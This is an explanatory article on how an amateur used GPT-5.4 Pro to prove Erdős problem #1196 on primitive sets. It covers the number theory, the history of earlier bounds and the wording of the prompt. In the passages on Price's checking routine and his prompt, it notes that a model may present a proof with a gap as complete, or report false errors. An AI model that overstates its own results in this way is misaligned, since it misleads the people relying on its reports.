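# Erdős problem #1196: how an amateur and GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof, and what it shows

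## Primitive sets and the question Erdős problem #1196 asks

On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old British amateur, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro an open question in number theory, number 1196 on a website that collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model produced a proof in about 80 minutes and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, took another 30 to write it up as a paper. Price had no advanced training and did not know the problem's history, as Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reported. Experts familiar with the problem accepted the proof. A few weeks later Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, rewrote it and used its method to prove further theorems. Price is one of that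 paper's eight authors, along with Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had worked on such questions since 2018.

### Primitive sets

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no number in it divides another. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gives the example {2, 5, 9, 21}. The numbers 9 and 21 share the factor 3, but neither divides the other. The set {2, 6} is not primitive, because 2 divides 6.

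The primes are the standard example. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, so no prime can divide a different one.

A less obvious example is the set of all whole numbers above x and up to 2x, written (x, 2x]. The smallest multiple of a number a, other than a itself, is 2a. If a is larger than x, then 2a is larger than 2x and falls outside the set. So the whole numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 form a primitive set. With 1,000 added, the set would not be primitive, because 1,000 divides 2,000.

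The most important primitive sets for #1196 are the sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2·2·3 has three. For k = 1 the set is the primes, and for k = 2 it is 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and so on. Each set is primitive because multiplying a number by a whole number above 1 adds at least one prime factor, so no number in the set divides another. Every whole number above 1 belongs to exactly one of these sets, which Alexeev and colleagues picture as layers with the primes at the bottom.

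A divisibility chain is a sequence of whole numbers in which each divides the next, such as 2, 4, 12, 60. It runs upward through the layers. Of any two numbers in a chain, the smaller divides the larger, so a primitive set contains at most one number from each chain. The 2026 proof depends on this fact.

Erdős came to primitive sets in the 1930s through numbers whose proper divisors add up to at least the number itself. The Greeks called a number perfect if the two are equal, as in 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Any multiple of a number on this list is also on it, so 12 and 18 are included because 6 is. Removing every number that is a multiple of an earlier one leaves 6, 20, 28, 70 and so on, a primitive set whose multiples make up the full list. Erdős used this set to give an elementary proof about how common the numbers on the full list are, and mathematicians then began to study primitive sets for their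 own sake.

### The Erdős sum

Many primitive sets are infinite, so they can't be compared by counting their members. Density, the share of all whole numbers that a set takes up, doesn't work either, since even the primes have density zero. Adding the reciprocals 1/a fails because the sum can be infinite. Over the primes up to x, it grows like log log x, which has no limit. (Logarithms here are natural, and log log x means the logarithm of log x.) Dividing each term by the logarithm of the prime makes the sum finite. In a 2020 note for Oxford's mathematics department, Lichtman says that the first sum "just barely" diverges and the second "just barely" converges.

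The measure that Erdős used is therefore

f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of the set A,

and it now bears the name Erdős sum. For {2, 5, 9, 21} the four terms are about 0.721, 0.124, 0.051 and 0.016, which makes 0.912. The number 1 has to stay out, because log 1 is zero and the term would be infinite. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum is finite for every primitive set, and that a single bound covers all of them.

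The weight 1/(a log a) is the derivative of log log a, the rate at which log log a grows as a increases. Adding the weights of all the whole numbers between two points therefore gives very nearly the difference between the values of log log at those points. For the numbers from 1,001 to 2,000, the logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.908 and that of 2,000 is about 7.601. Taking logarithms again gives about 1.933 and 2.028. Their difference, before rounding, is 0.096, which matches the Erdős sum of the whole set to three decimal places.

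The Erdős sum measures how much of the number line a set fills, on a scale that heavily compresses large numbers. All the whole numbers from 2 up to 1 followed by a hundred zeros have a combined weight of only about 6.2. The stretch from x to 2x gets shorter on this scale as x grows, and between one million and two million its length is 0.049. In 2022, Lichtman also interpreted the sum as a rough measure of the density of the set's multiples.

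The Erdős sum of the primes is about 1.6366. The first four primes supply about three quarters of this, with 2 contributing 0.721, 3 contributing 0.303, 5 contributing 0.124 and 7 contributing 0.073. All the primes above 1,000 supply only about 0.14. No primitive set has a larger sum than the primes, which Erdős conjectured and Lichtman (2022) proved in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*. But this maximum depends so heavily on 2, 3, 5 and 7 that it reveals little about primitive sets containing only large numbers, which are the subject of #1196.

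### The conjecture

Suppose that every member of a primitive set A is at least x. Erdős and two fellow Hungarians, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, conjectured that

f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1) as x → ∞.

Alexeev and colleagues date the question to 1966, as does a feature in Nature, but the earliest paper they cite for it appeared in print in 1970. In his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), which has the same title as the joint paper, Tao calls the question one of the best-known open problems in the study of primitive sets.

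The symbol o(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. For a tolerance of 0.01, for example, there must be a threshold such that no primitive set whose members all lie above it has an Erdős sum of more than 1.01. The threshold may be enormous, but it has to be the same for every set. Without that requirement the conjecture would be trivial, because removing the members below x from any one primitive set leaves the tail of a convergent sum, which shrinks to zero as x increases. The conjecture is difficult because a new set can be chosen for each x, designed to have as large a sum as possible using only numbers above x.

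Alexeev and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result than the conjecture. Their bound is 1 + O(1/log x), so the error is at most a fixed multiple of 1/log x. That quantity shrinks slowly, since halving it requires squaring x.

It isn't obvious why the answer should be 1, because the examples so far might suggest that the limit is 0. The numbers from one million to two million have a sum of 0.049, and the primes above one million have a sum of about 0.07. Both sums go to zero as the starting point increases.

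The smallest number with exactly k prime factors is 2ᵏ, so when k is large, all such numbers are large. Lichtman calculated the Erdős sum of the set of these numbers for different values of k. The sums fall from 1.6366 at k = 1 to a minimum at k = 6, then appear to climb again, and he proved that they tend to 1. Alexeev and colleagues quote a later formula in which the sum falls short of 1 by about 0.0656 · k²/2ᵏ for large k. At k = 20 the shortfall is less than one ten-thousandth, and the smallest number in the set is 1,048,576. So a primitive set can lie entirely above one million and still have a sum of almost 1. No bound below 1 can hold, and the conjecture is that no primitive set does better in the limit as its smallest member grows.

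A rough calculation shows where the 1 comes from. If u = log log n, the share of numbers near n with exactly k prime factors is roughly uᵏ⁻¹e⁻ᵘ/(k−1)!, where (k−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k−1. The Erdős sum adds up these shares along the log log scale, so it is approximately the area under the graph of this formula, which is 1 for every k. The approximation is poor for small numbers, which is why the sum for the primes is 1.6366, but it improves as k grows. This calculation covers only single layers. A primitive set can also mix numbers from different layers, and before April 2026 nobody could rule out that some mixture would have a sum well above 1. The best proven upper bound was about 1.399.

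The proof rules this out with random divisibility chains. These are Markov chains, which means each step depends only on the current position. The probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes. Its value Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ over the divisors of n is log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2, log 3 and log 2, and the others contribute 0, so the total is log 12.

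### The website, the model and the proof checker

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched the Erdős Problems site in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which of Erdős's questions were still open. Each problem has its own page, where visitors have been able to discuss it since August 2025. According to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the database listed 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, of which 576 had an answer. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, the site's page for the problem, credits the solution to "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)".

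OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 as the more powerful and more expensive version of GPT-5.4, available on ChatGPT's Pro and Enterprise plans. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that it scored 38.0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, gives its knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, seven months before Price's session. OpenAI soon released a stronger model, which it described in *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

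Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Formalising a proof means writing it in such a language, where everything must be precise, including the statement of the problem. In Google DeepMind's Lean version of the conjecture, *Erdős Problem 1196*, the error term has to be a single function of x, fixed before anyone picks x or the set. A statement can be formalised without being proved, but the label "Proved (Lean)" on Bloom's page means that a proof has also passed the computer's check.

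## What mathematicians had proved before 2026

The English mathematician Harold Davenport proved that the multiples of the numbers in the primitive set 6, 20, 28, 70 and so on make up a definite, positive share of all whole numbers, which Lichtman puts at about 24.76%. Davenport's proof needed heavy analysis. Erdős reproved the theorem using the fact that the reciprocals of the numbers in the set have a finite sum. The multiples of any primitive set with that property have a well-defined density, as Lichtman and Pomerance (2018) recall in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*.

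In 1934 Abram Besicovitch refuted a conjecture of Davenport's by building primitive sets that contain nearly half of all the numbers up to certain points. A year later Felix Behrend and Erdős proved that, for any primitive set, this share must also come arbitrarily close to zero further along. Erdős derived this from a stronger result, the bound on the Erdős sum, and most of the later bounds started from that proof.

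### Erdős's argument of 1935

Let P(a) be the largest prime factor of a. Each member a of a primitive set has a family, which consists of all numbers ab where every prime factor of b is at least P(a). The family includes a itself, because b can be 1. For example, the largest prime factor of 12 is 3, so b can be any odd number, and the family of 12 is 12, 36, 60, 84 and so on.

The families of two different members never overlap. When the prime factors of a number are written in increasing order, as in 60 = 2·2·3·5, the number belongs to the family of a exactly when a is the product of the first few factors. So 60 belongs only to the families of 2, 4, 12 and 60. Each of these numbers divides the next, so a primitive set contains at most one of them. Alexeev and colleagues now treat the sequence 60, 12, 4, 2, 1 as a path of the Mertens chain, the process that always divides by the largest prime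 factor.

Because the families don't overlap, their densities add up to at most 1. The family of 12 has density 1/24, since one number in 12 is a multiple of 12 and half of those have an odd b. In general, each prime p below P(a) rules out a fraction 1/p of the possible values of b, so the family of a has density 1/a times the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below P(a).

The factor e^γ enters through a nineteenth-century theorem of Franz Mertens. It states that the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes below y is close to e^−γ/log y, where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant. For the primes below 101, for example, the product is about 0.120 and the estimate is 0.122. So the family of a has density close to e^−γ/(a log P(a)). Adding these densities over the whole set and multiplying through by e^γ gives, apart from corrections for small primes,

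the sum of 1/(a log P(a)) over all a in A ≤ e^γ ≈ 1.781.

The Erdős sum has log a in place of log P(a). Since log a is at least as large, each term of the Erdős sum is at most the corresponding term here, so the same bound holds.

This last step overestimates the term unless a is prime. For a = 12, it replaces log 12 ≈ 2.48 with log 3 ≈ 1.10, which more than doubles the term. The overestimate is much larger when the largest prime factor of a is far smaller than a.

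### When the conjecture dates from

Besides 1966 and 1970, a third year appears for the conjecture that became #1196: Lichtman's abstract, as published in 2023, gives 1968.

The confusion probably comes from two papers by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi with the same title, *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*. The first, from 1966, sharpened a theorem of Davenport and Erdős on infinite divisibility chains inside sets that are not too sparse. Zentralblatt MATH, a catalogue of mathematical publications, describes the paper's results as theorems about chains, which are the subject of a separate question on Bloom's site, #1217. The second paper is a survey for a 1968 number theory conference in Debrecen, Hungary. It reviews the mathematicians' recent work and lists problems they could not settle. Zentralblatt gives its year of printing as 1970.

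Alexeev and colleagues date both #1196 and #1217 to 1966, but they cite the 1966 paper only for #1217. For #1196 they cite the Debrecen survey, as Lichtman does. So 1968 is the best date for the conjecture, though it appeared in print in 1970.

### From 2.886 to e^γ

For decades most of the progress was on a related question, number 164 on Bloom's site, which asks whether the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. Sources also differ on when Erdős posed this question. Lichtman and Pomerance place it in a 1988 seminar in Limoges, but the written version of the lecture is dated 21 October 1986, and Alexeev and colleagues also cite a 1976 article.

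Erdős's 1935 argument gives a bound for all primitive sets, but making the bound explicit requires care with small numbers. Erdős and Z. Zhang calculated it as 2.886, and Robin later lowered this to 2.77. Neither result was published separately, but Erdős and Zhang reported both in a 1993 paper that used another method to reach 1.84. In 1995 Clark claimed the bound e^γ ≈ 1.781, but Lichtman and Pomerance judged the brief argument incomplete. They gave a full proof in 2018, published in 2019.

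A natural way to close the gap between 1.781 and the primes' sum of 1.6366 was to group the members of a primitive set by their smallest prime factor. Lichtman and Pomerance called a prime p Erdős strong if no primitive set of numbers with smallest prime factor p has a larger sum than p alone. If every prime is Erdős strong, then no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes.

Erdős's argument gives a simple test for it. All the families of members with smallest prime factor p fit inside the set of numbers with smallest prime factor p. That set has density 1/p times the product of (1 − 1/q) over the primes q below p. The members can therefore contribute at most e^γ times this density, unless p is itself a member. So p is Erdős strong whenever

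e^γ · (the product of (1 − 1/q) over all primes q below p) ≤ 1/log p.

The two sides agree in the limit by Mertens' theorem, and whether p passes the test depends on which side is slightly larger at p. Lichtman and Pomerance checked the first hundred million primes, up to about 2 billion. Every odd prime among them passes, but 2 fails because e^γ ≈ 1.781 is greater than 1/log 2 ≈ 1.443.

Checking more primes could not have completed the proof, because infinitely many primes are known to fail the test. Lichtman and Pomerance suggested that the first odd prime to fail may lie near 1.9 · 10²¹⁵, far beyond the reach of any computer search. The failures follow the same pattern as the errors in the standard formula that approximates the number of primes up to x. The formula overestimates this number for most x, but it switches between overestimating and underestimating infinitely often. If the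 Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function hold, 99.999973% of primes pass the test, in a suitable sense of density.

Other evidence made the conjecture look fragile. The Erdős sum is the integral, over all t greater than 1, of the simpler sums of 1/aᵗ. The primes maximise these simpler sums only when t is greater than about 1.14. If they did so for every t greater than 1, they would maximise the Erdős sum too. Replacing log a with log a + 1.04 in the Erdős sum also makes the conjecture false. Lichtman later wrote that the failures in the prime race had perhaps suggested that the conjecture was false, or beyond the reach of methods that don't assume unproved hypotheses.

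Zhang proved a special case in 1991, showing that the primes have the largest sum of 1/(n log n) among primitive sets whose members have at most four prime factors. In *A generalization of primitive sets and a conjecture of Erdős*, Chan, Lichtman and Pomerance (2020) proved the same for sets in which no member divides the product of two others, but described the full conjecture as still out of reach.

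### Lichtman's proof and the bound 1.399

A deeper limitation of the 1935 argument is that it also applies to some sets that aren't primitive, such as {3, 6}. Although 3 divides 6, the family of 3 contains only odd numbers and the family of 6 only even ones, so the families don't overlap and Erdős's reasoning still applies. The same is true of many other sets in which some members divide others. Lichtman proved that e^γ is the correct limit for this wider class of sets, even if all the members are large. Better estimates alone therefore could not have brought the bound for #1196 below 1.781. A proof had to use divisibility relations, like that between 3 and 6, that don't make Erdős's families overlap.

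In February 2022, Lichtman found a way to use some of them by looking at the second-largest prime factor of each member as well as the largest. Each member a can be written as P(a)^(1 + v), where P(a) is its largest prime factor, so v is 0 for a prime and 1 for the square of a prime.

Erdős's replacement of log a with log P(a) overstates the term by a factor of 1 + v, so Lichtman divides by that factor. This improves the bound substantially when v is large, but only slightly when v is small. Lichtman also showed that a primitive set can't contain many numbers with small v. The families of the members with exponent below 1 + v have a total density of at most about √v, whereas Erdős's argument gives only an upper bound of 1.

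Lichtman proves the √v bound by enlarging the families. He multiplies each member a by every number c whose prime factors all lie between q and q^(1/√v), where q is the second-largest prime factor of a. When v = 1/4, for example, the upper limit is q². The families of all these products ac still don't overlap.

Suppose that a = 3q, where q is a prime above 51,000. The prime factors of c can then be 3, 5 and 7, so one of the products is 15q. If 15q were also in the set, its family would appear twice and the enlarged families would overlap. But a primitive set can't contain both numbers, because 3q divides 15q. Erdős's original families for 3q and 15q would not overlap, since 3, q are not the first two factors in the list 3, 5, q.

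By Mertens' theorem, the reciprocals of the numbers c add up to about 1/√v, so the enlargement multiplies the density attached to each member by about that factor, which is 2 in the example. The enlarged families still have a total density of at most 1, so the total density of the original families is at most √v, or one half in the example.

The bound improves least for a set that reaches the √v limit for every v between 0 and 1, because its members are as close to prime as a primitive set permits. With w = √v, dividing each piece of density by 1 + v and adding up the pieces gives the integral of 1/(1 + w²) from w = 0 to w = 1, which is π/4 ≈ 0.785. This lowers Erdős's bound from e^γ to e^γ · π/4 ≈ 1.399 for primitive sets of large numbers.

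This saving of about a fifth was more than enough to prove #164. It outweighs the tiny fluctuations in the prime race, so every odd prime is Erdős strong. If a primitive set contains 2, it contains no other even number, and the result for odd primes implies that its sum is at most that of the primes. If the set doesn't contain 2, Lichtman showed that its sum is below 1.60, which is less than the sum for the primes. The primes therefore have the largest sum. Whether 2 is Erdős strong remained open, because the best upper bound for a primitive set of even numbers without 2 was 0.80, while the sum for 2 alone is 0.72.

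### Why the method stopped short of 1

To settle #1196 in the same way, someone would have had to lower the factor from π/4 ≈ 0.785 to e^−γ ≈ 0.561, which exactly cancels e^γ. Lichtman noted that a wider range of primes for c would improve on π/4, but that the proof that the families stay separate doesn't work for any power larger than 1/√v.

Using more of the prime factors is another possible improvement, but the calculation soon becomes difficult. With two primes, the single number v described how a member is built, and the problem came down to one integral in one variable. If the k largest prime factors matter, the description needs all their relative sizes. One would have to determine how much density a primitive set can give to each combination of sizes, then find the arrangement with the largest total. This is an optimisation in about k dimensions, and the constraints interact, because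 enlarging a family at one place in the list of prime factors can make it conflict with a family enlarged at another.

The sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors illustrate such a calculation. Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong (2023), in *On Erdős sums of almost primes*, studied the ratio log P(a)/log a, which is the part of each term in Erdős's bound that is not wasted. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the prime factors of a, from largest to smallest. For large k, the ratios log p₂/log p₁, log p₃/log p₂ and so on behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of log P(a)/log a then becomes an integral with one variable for each ratio. With a single ratio, the integral equals log 2 ≈ 0.693. As the number of ratios grows, it tends to e^−γ. For these sets, the waste in the 1935 argument therefore accounts for the whole factor e^γ, and the Erdős sum tends to 1.

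In this case the distribution of the ratios is known in advance, but a proof along these lines for an arbitrary primitive set would have to cover the worst distribution that primitivity allows.

### Why 1 cannot be lowered

In 2018, Lichtman and Pomerance could prove only that the sums for numbers with exactly k prime factors all stay above some positive constant. This lower bound left open whether the 1 in the conjecture could be replaced by a smaller number.

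Computing the sums directly is slow. Bayless, Kinlaw and Klyve added up the terms as far as 10¹² and estimated the rest, but for k = 4 this only placed the sum between 0.407 and 1.189. Lichtman (2019), in *Almost primes and the Banks-Martin conjecture*, instead wrote each sum as an integral that a computer can evaluate quickly from values of the Riemann zeta function. This gave 20 digits for each k up to 10, and smaller tables of differences from 1 up to k = 20. Rounded to five decimal places, the values are:

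| Number of prime factors, k | Erdős sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63662 |
| 2 | 1.14482 |
| 3 | 1.03084 |
| 4 | 0.99734 |
| 5 | 0.98888 |
| 6 | 0.98875 |
| 7 | 0.99102 |
| 8 | 0.99354 |
| 9 | 0.99562 |
| 10 | 0.99715 |
| 20 | 0.99999 |

William Banks and Greg Martin had conjectured in 2013 that the sums always decrease as k increases. The rise from k = 6 to k = 7 disproves this. Lichtman also proved that the sum is smallest at k = 6 and, in the same paper, that the sums tend to 1, which rules out any constant below 1 in #1196.

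The 2019 proof showed only that the difference from 1 shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/√k, although the computed values were approaching 1 much faster. Gorodetsky and colleagues proved the faster rate with the formula in which the sums fall short of 1 by about 0.0656 · k²/2ᵏ. The formula is still rough at k = 20, where it gives a shortfall of 0.000025 and the computed value is 0.0000145, because the terms it leaves out become negligible only slowly. It implies that the sums increase from some point on. In November 2026, Padhi proved in *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* that they increase at every step from k = 6.

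The prime 2 causes the dip below 1. Padhi also proved that the sums over odd numbers alone decrease at every step and tend to 1/2. Odd numbers therefore always contribute more than 1/2, so the whole shortfall comes from even numbers.

This difference led Lichtman in 2022 to revise a broader conjecture of Banks and Martin by excluding the prime 2. The revised conjecture applies to any set of odd primes and the numbers that have at least k prime factors, all from that set. It states that, among primitive sets of these numbers, the set of those with exactly k prime factors has the largest Erdős sum. Lichtman pointed out that this would imply #1196. Both conjectures were still open in early April 2026.

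## How Liam Price got the proof from GPT-5.4 Pro

Price knew none of this history when he gave the question to ChatGPT one Monday afternoon. "I didn't know what the problem was," he told Scientific American. He was trying Erdős problems on the model, as he sometimes did, to see what it would come up with. He must at least have known the subject, because he mentioned primitive sets in his prompt.

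Accounts of Price's education differ. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes him as working from home in southwest England, with no formal training in mathematics, and says he has not yet attended university. Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. Both can be true if "college" has its common British meaning of a place to study between the ages of 16 and 18. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) mistakenly calls him an amateur from the US. In the joint paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Price is the only one of the eight authors without an institutional affiliation.

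### Working with Kevin Barreto

Price met Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, in the summer of 2025 in an online chat group about AI on Discord. Barreto had the mathematical knowledge that Price lacked. At 17 he was reading the newest research in analytic number theory, according to the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity. He began working seriously on Erdős problems in November 2025, after the startup Harmonic used its AI system Aristotle to partially solve one. By early December he had solved one problem without AI and made progress on another.

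That month the two friends began giving ChatGPT open problems in batches. They started with a free version and chose the problems at random from Bloom's site. They soon found that GPT-5.2, then the current model, made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved. Barreto told Quanta that they learned to word their prompts to get around this, "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

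Their first apparent success was with #333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers that Erdős himself had already settled in a 1977 paper. Barreto posted a proof early on Christmas morning, believing that this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out the 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice", and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly.

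By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, a question about when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, although Varsity notes that the arguments resembled existing work. Barreto had Aristotle formalise the proof in Lean.

Scientific American reports that an AI researcher gave each of the pair a ChatGPT Pro subscription to encourage them. Price's subscription later gave him access to GPT-5.4 Pro.

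Price also developed a routine for checking answers. He asks the model for a solution, then pastes it into a fresh chat and asks the model to check it. The fresh chat contains none of the earlier conversation, so the model is less likely to repeat an assumption it made there. He repeats this until he has something that looks workable. Castelvecchi describes the same habit in Price and Barreto, who both make ChatGPT try again until it responds that the proof looks correct.

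This test is weak because language models miss many errors and report others that don't exist, as Castelvecchi also notes. An answer can pass several rounds and still be wrong. Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions himself. The routine helps him discard bad answers, but he has relied on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who are able and willing to check the answers that remain.

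Price kept working on problems from the site after April. *Erdős Problem #1054* (2026), a 24 June compilation of forum proofs, lists "Liam Price/GPT-5.5 Pro" as a contributor, along with Tao and Bloom.

It is much less clear how often Price failed before he tried #1196. His interviews with Scientific American and Quanta don't give the number of problems on which the model made no progress. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded AI attempts on Erdős problems, with a success rate of one to two per cent, or one success in every 50 to 100 attempts. That rate comes from other people's attempts and predates GPT-5.4, so it isn't an estimate of Price's own record. But it suggests that anyone who gave the models problems in batches would have had many failures.

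Tao wrote on the discussion thread of Bloom's page for #1196 that people were running the models thousands of times on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the runs that at least partly succeeded.

### The prompt

Price obtained the proof with a single prompt, which contained a few lines of instructions, the problem, and a reminder underneath. A reader of the shared chat copied the prompt into *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion pr337h4m started on the technology forum Hacker News.

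Price began with "don't search the internet". ChatGPT can search while it works, and a search for this question could easily have led to Bloom's site, which listed it as open. After the experience with GPT-5.2, Price had good reason to keep that information out of the chat. One commenter in pr337h4m's thread thought this instruction was the key to the success, because otherwise the model might have concluded that nobody could solve the problem. Another objected that the model had already learned from the internet. That objection is fair. Lichtman's paper with the bound of 1.399 had been public for more than three years when the model's training data ended, so the model may have recognised the question even without searching.

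The ban on searching also meant that the model couldn't look for an existing solution, a check that Barreto and Price had missed with #333. If an obscure paper already contained a proof, a person would have had to find it afterwards.

Next, Price presented the task as a test of how well the model could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". He mentioned neither Erdős nor that the problem was open, and since test questions normally have answers, his wording implied that a solution was within reach. This was a milder version of the trick he and Barreto had used on GPT-5.2, since he did not pretend that the problem was easy.

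A commenter on Hacker News wondered whether the words "novel and creative" had pushed the model towards an unconventional approach, and another replied that even trivial changes of wording can noticeably shift a model's benchmark scores. If the words did help the model avoid the usual approach, Price didn't plan it, because he didn't know what the usual approach was.

He also told the model that the problem was about "number theory and primitive sets". He put this phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that he had a standard prompt and filled in the subject for each problem. The hint may have brought up relevant theorems sooner, but it can't have added much, because the conjecture is explicitly about primitive sets. Price suggested no method, and his instructions don't mention Markov chains or the von Mangoldt function. Physics World's statement that he entered the problem "without other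 information" is therefore nearly true of the mathematics, though it overlooks the rest of the prompt.

Lichtman had also sought help from AI, but with a different question. He wrote on the forum that he had periodically asked Noam Brown at OpenAI, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, about the optimisation problem that arises from tracking the k largest prime factors. The results were mixed, even for small k. Lichtman's question already assumed the approach of the earlier proofs, whereas Price used the original question, which left the model free to start somewhere else. Price's ignorance of the history may therefore have been an advantage, although newer or stronger models could explain the difference just as well.

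Price then demanded a "full unconditional proof or disproof". An unconditional proof doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. "Full" ruled out partial progress, such as lowering the bound from 1.399 to 1.3, which would have interested specialists but not answered the question. By allowing for a disproof, Price also avoided telling the model whether the conjecture was true. According to a post on Bloom's page, the reasoning summary shows that the model spent part of the run looking for counterexamples.

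This demand is risky because a model that isn't invited to report failure may present an argument with a gap as a complete proof. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce something that looks convincing, and that checking it for mistakes takes a lot of time. GPT-5.4 Pro's claim to have proved the conjecture was therefore little evidence that the proof was correct.

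The reminder came below the problem and opened with "REMEMBER". Price repeated that the argument had to be unconditional and might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The repetition may have made the model less likely to give up when a routine argument failed, or to settle for one that almost worked. Its position at the end of the prompt could matter too.

All of these effects are guesses, because Price did not run the problem with one part of the prompt removed. The later repeat runs on GPT-5.4 Pro, most of which also produced proofs, weren't designed to compare wordings. The prompt was not enough without a strong model. A Hacker News user who tried it on ChatGPT's free plan reported that it did not get close to a proof. That was only one attempt, but it fits the simplest explanation, that the model mattered more than the phrasing.

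### The run and the comparison with #851

According to the chat, the model thought for 80 minutes and 17 seconds before it answered. It took about 30 more minutes to turn the answer into a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use.

Alexeev and colleagues call this "an autonomous run" of GPT-5.4 Pro. That is accurate for the mathematics, since Price did not supply an idea for the proof or correct the model during the run. He chose the problem, the model and the wording, and he decided the answer was worth showing to someone.

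On the forum Price described the result as a "one-shot (supposed) solution", meaning that the model produced it in reply to the first prompt. "Supposed" was appropriate, since he could not judge the proof himself. He contrasted it with #851, another problem on Bloom's site, which had taken over 20 continuations (further messages that set the model to work again in the same conversation) and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

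By these figures, #851 took 11 to 15 times as much reasoning as #1196. But that reasoning was spread over more than 20 continuations, averaging less than an hour each, so the single run on #1196 was longer than a typical continuation on #851. #1196 stood out because Price never had to go back to the model for another attempt.

This also makes it easier to tell who did what. Someone who continues a conversation 20 times decides each time whether the latest answer is good enough and what to write next. Even a short message that a step looks wrong can give the model useful guidance. Judging how much Price contributed to #851 would therefore require reading the whole exchange, whereas everything he contributed to #1196 before the proof appeared is in one short prompt.

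### From the chat to the forum

Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who realised it was special and notified experts. They soon took an interest. Barreto told the forum that he would soon join the AI for Science team at OpenAI, the company behind the model, The Decoder reported.

Price posted the solution on the discussion page for #1196, where specialists began to examine and rework the argument. Attention turned to the prompt later in the discussion. Tao said the model seemed to have been lucky to find the one approach that worked, and suggested publishing a record of its reasoning to see how many similar approaches it had tried first. A participant replied with a link to the original chat. By 17 April, four days after the run, another user had continued that chat to ask GPT-5.4 Pro how it had found the proof.

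## How the proof works

A primitive set contains at most one number from any divisibility chain. The proof turns this fact into a bound by choosing a chain at random, so each number n has some probability of being in the chain. The sum of these probabilities over the members of a primitive set is the average number of them that the chain contains, which is at most 1.

The proof works with mass, which behaves like probability except that the total can be any number M. If chains have a total mass of M, and the chains through each n have a mass of at least 1/(n log n), then every primitive set has an Erdős sum of at most M. Ordinary probabilities, where M is 1, cannot meet this condition for every n, because the primes have an Erdős sum of 1.6366. For #1196, only the numbers from x upwards need this much mass, and M has to be close to 1.

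Alexeev and colleagues point out that a suitable random chain must exist if the conjecture is true. A theorem by Richard Stanley on ordered sets implies that whenever M is a valid bound for all primitive sets, some random chain with total mass M proves it. However, the theorem does not give a practical way to find that chain.

### The LYM inequality

In 1966 David Lubell used an argument of this kind in a short proof about families of subsets in which no subset contains another. The inequality behind the proof is now called the LYM inequality, after Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin.

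For example, multiplying the members of each subset of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives the divisors of 210. One subset contains another exactly when its product is a multiple of the other's, so a family of the kind Lubell studied becomes a primitive set.

A random path starts at 210, which has four prime factors. Each step divides the current number by one of its prime factors, all equally likely, until the path reaches 1. The path passes through exactly one of the six divisors with two prime factors, which are 6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35. By symmetry, it passes through each of them with probability 1/6. For each of the four primes and each of the four divisors with three prime factors, the probability is 1/4.

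By the LYM inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1 over any primitive set of divisors. For {2, 15, 21, 35} the total is 1/4 + 3/6 = 3/4. Since no divisor has a probability below 1/6, a primitive set of divisors of 210 has at most six members. With N primes instead of four, the probability that the path passes through a given divisor with k prime factors is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k of the N primes.

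Alexeev and colleagues describe their arguments as generalisations of Lubell's. The whole numbers are harder than the divisors of 210, because there is no largest number to start from and the mass that each n needs is fixed in advance at 1/(n log n). Choosing each prime factor with the same probability does not come close to preserving these masses, as Tao wrote in the discussion thread on Bloom's page.

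### The von Mangoldt chain

The proof uses different probabilities. The von Mangoldt chain moves from a number n above 1 to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, for each divisor q of n. These probabilities add up to 1 because the values of Λ over the divisors of n add up to log n. The chain stops when it reaches 1.

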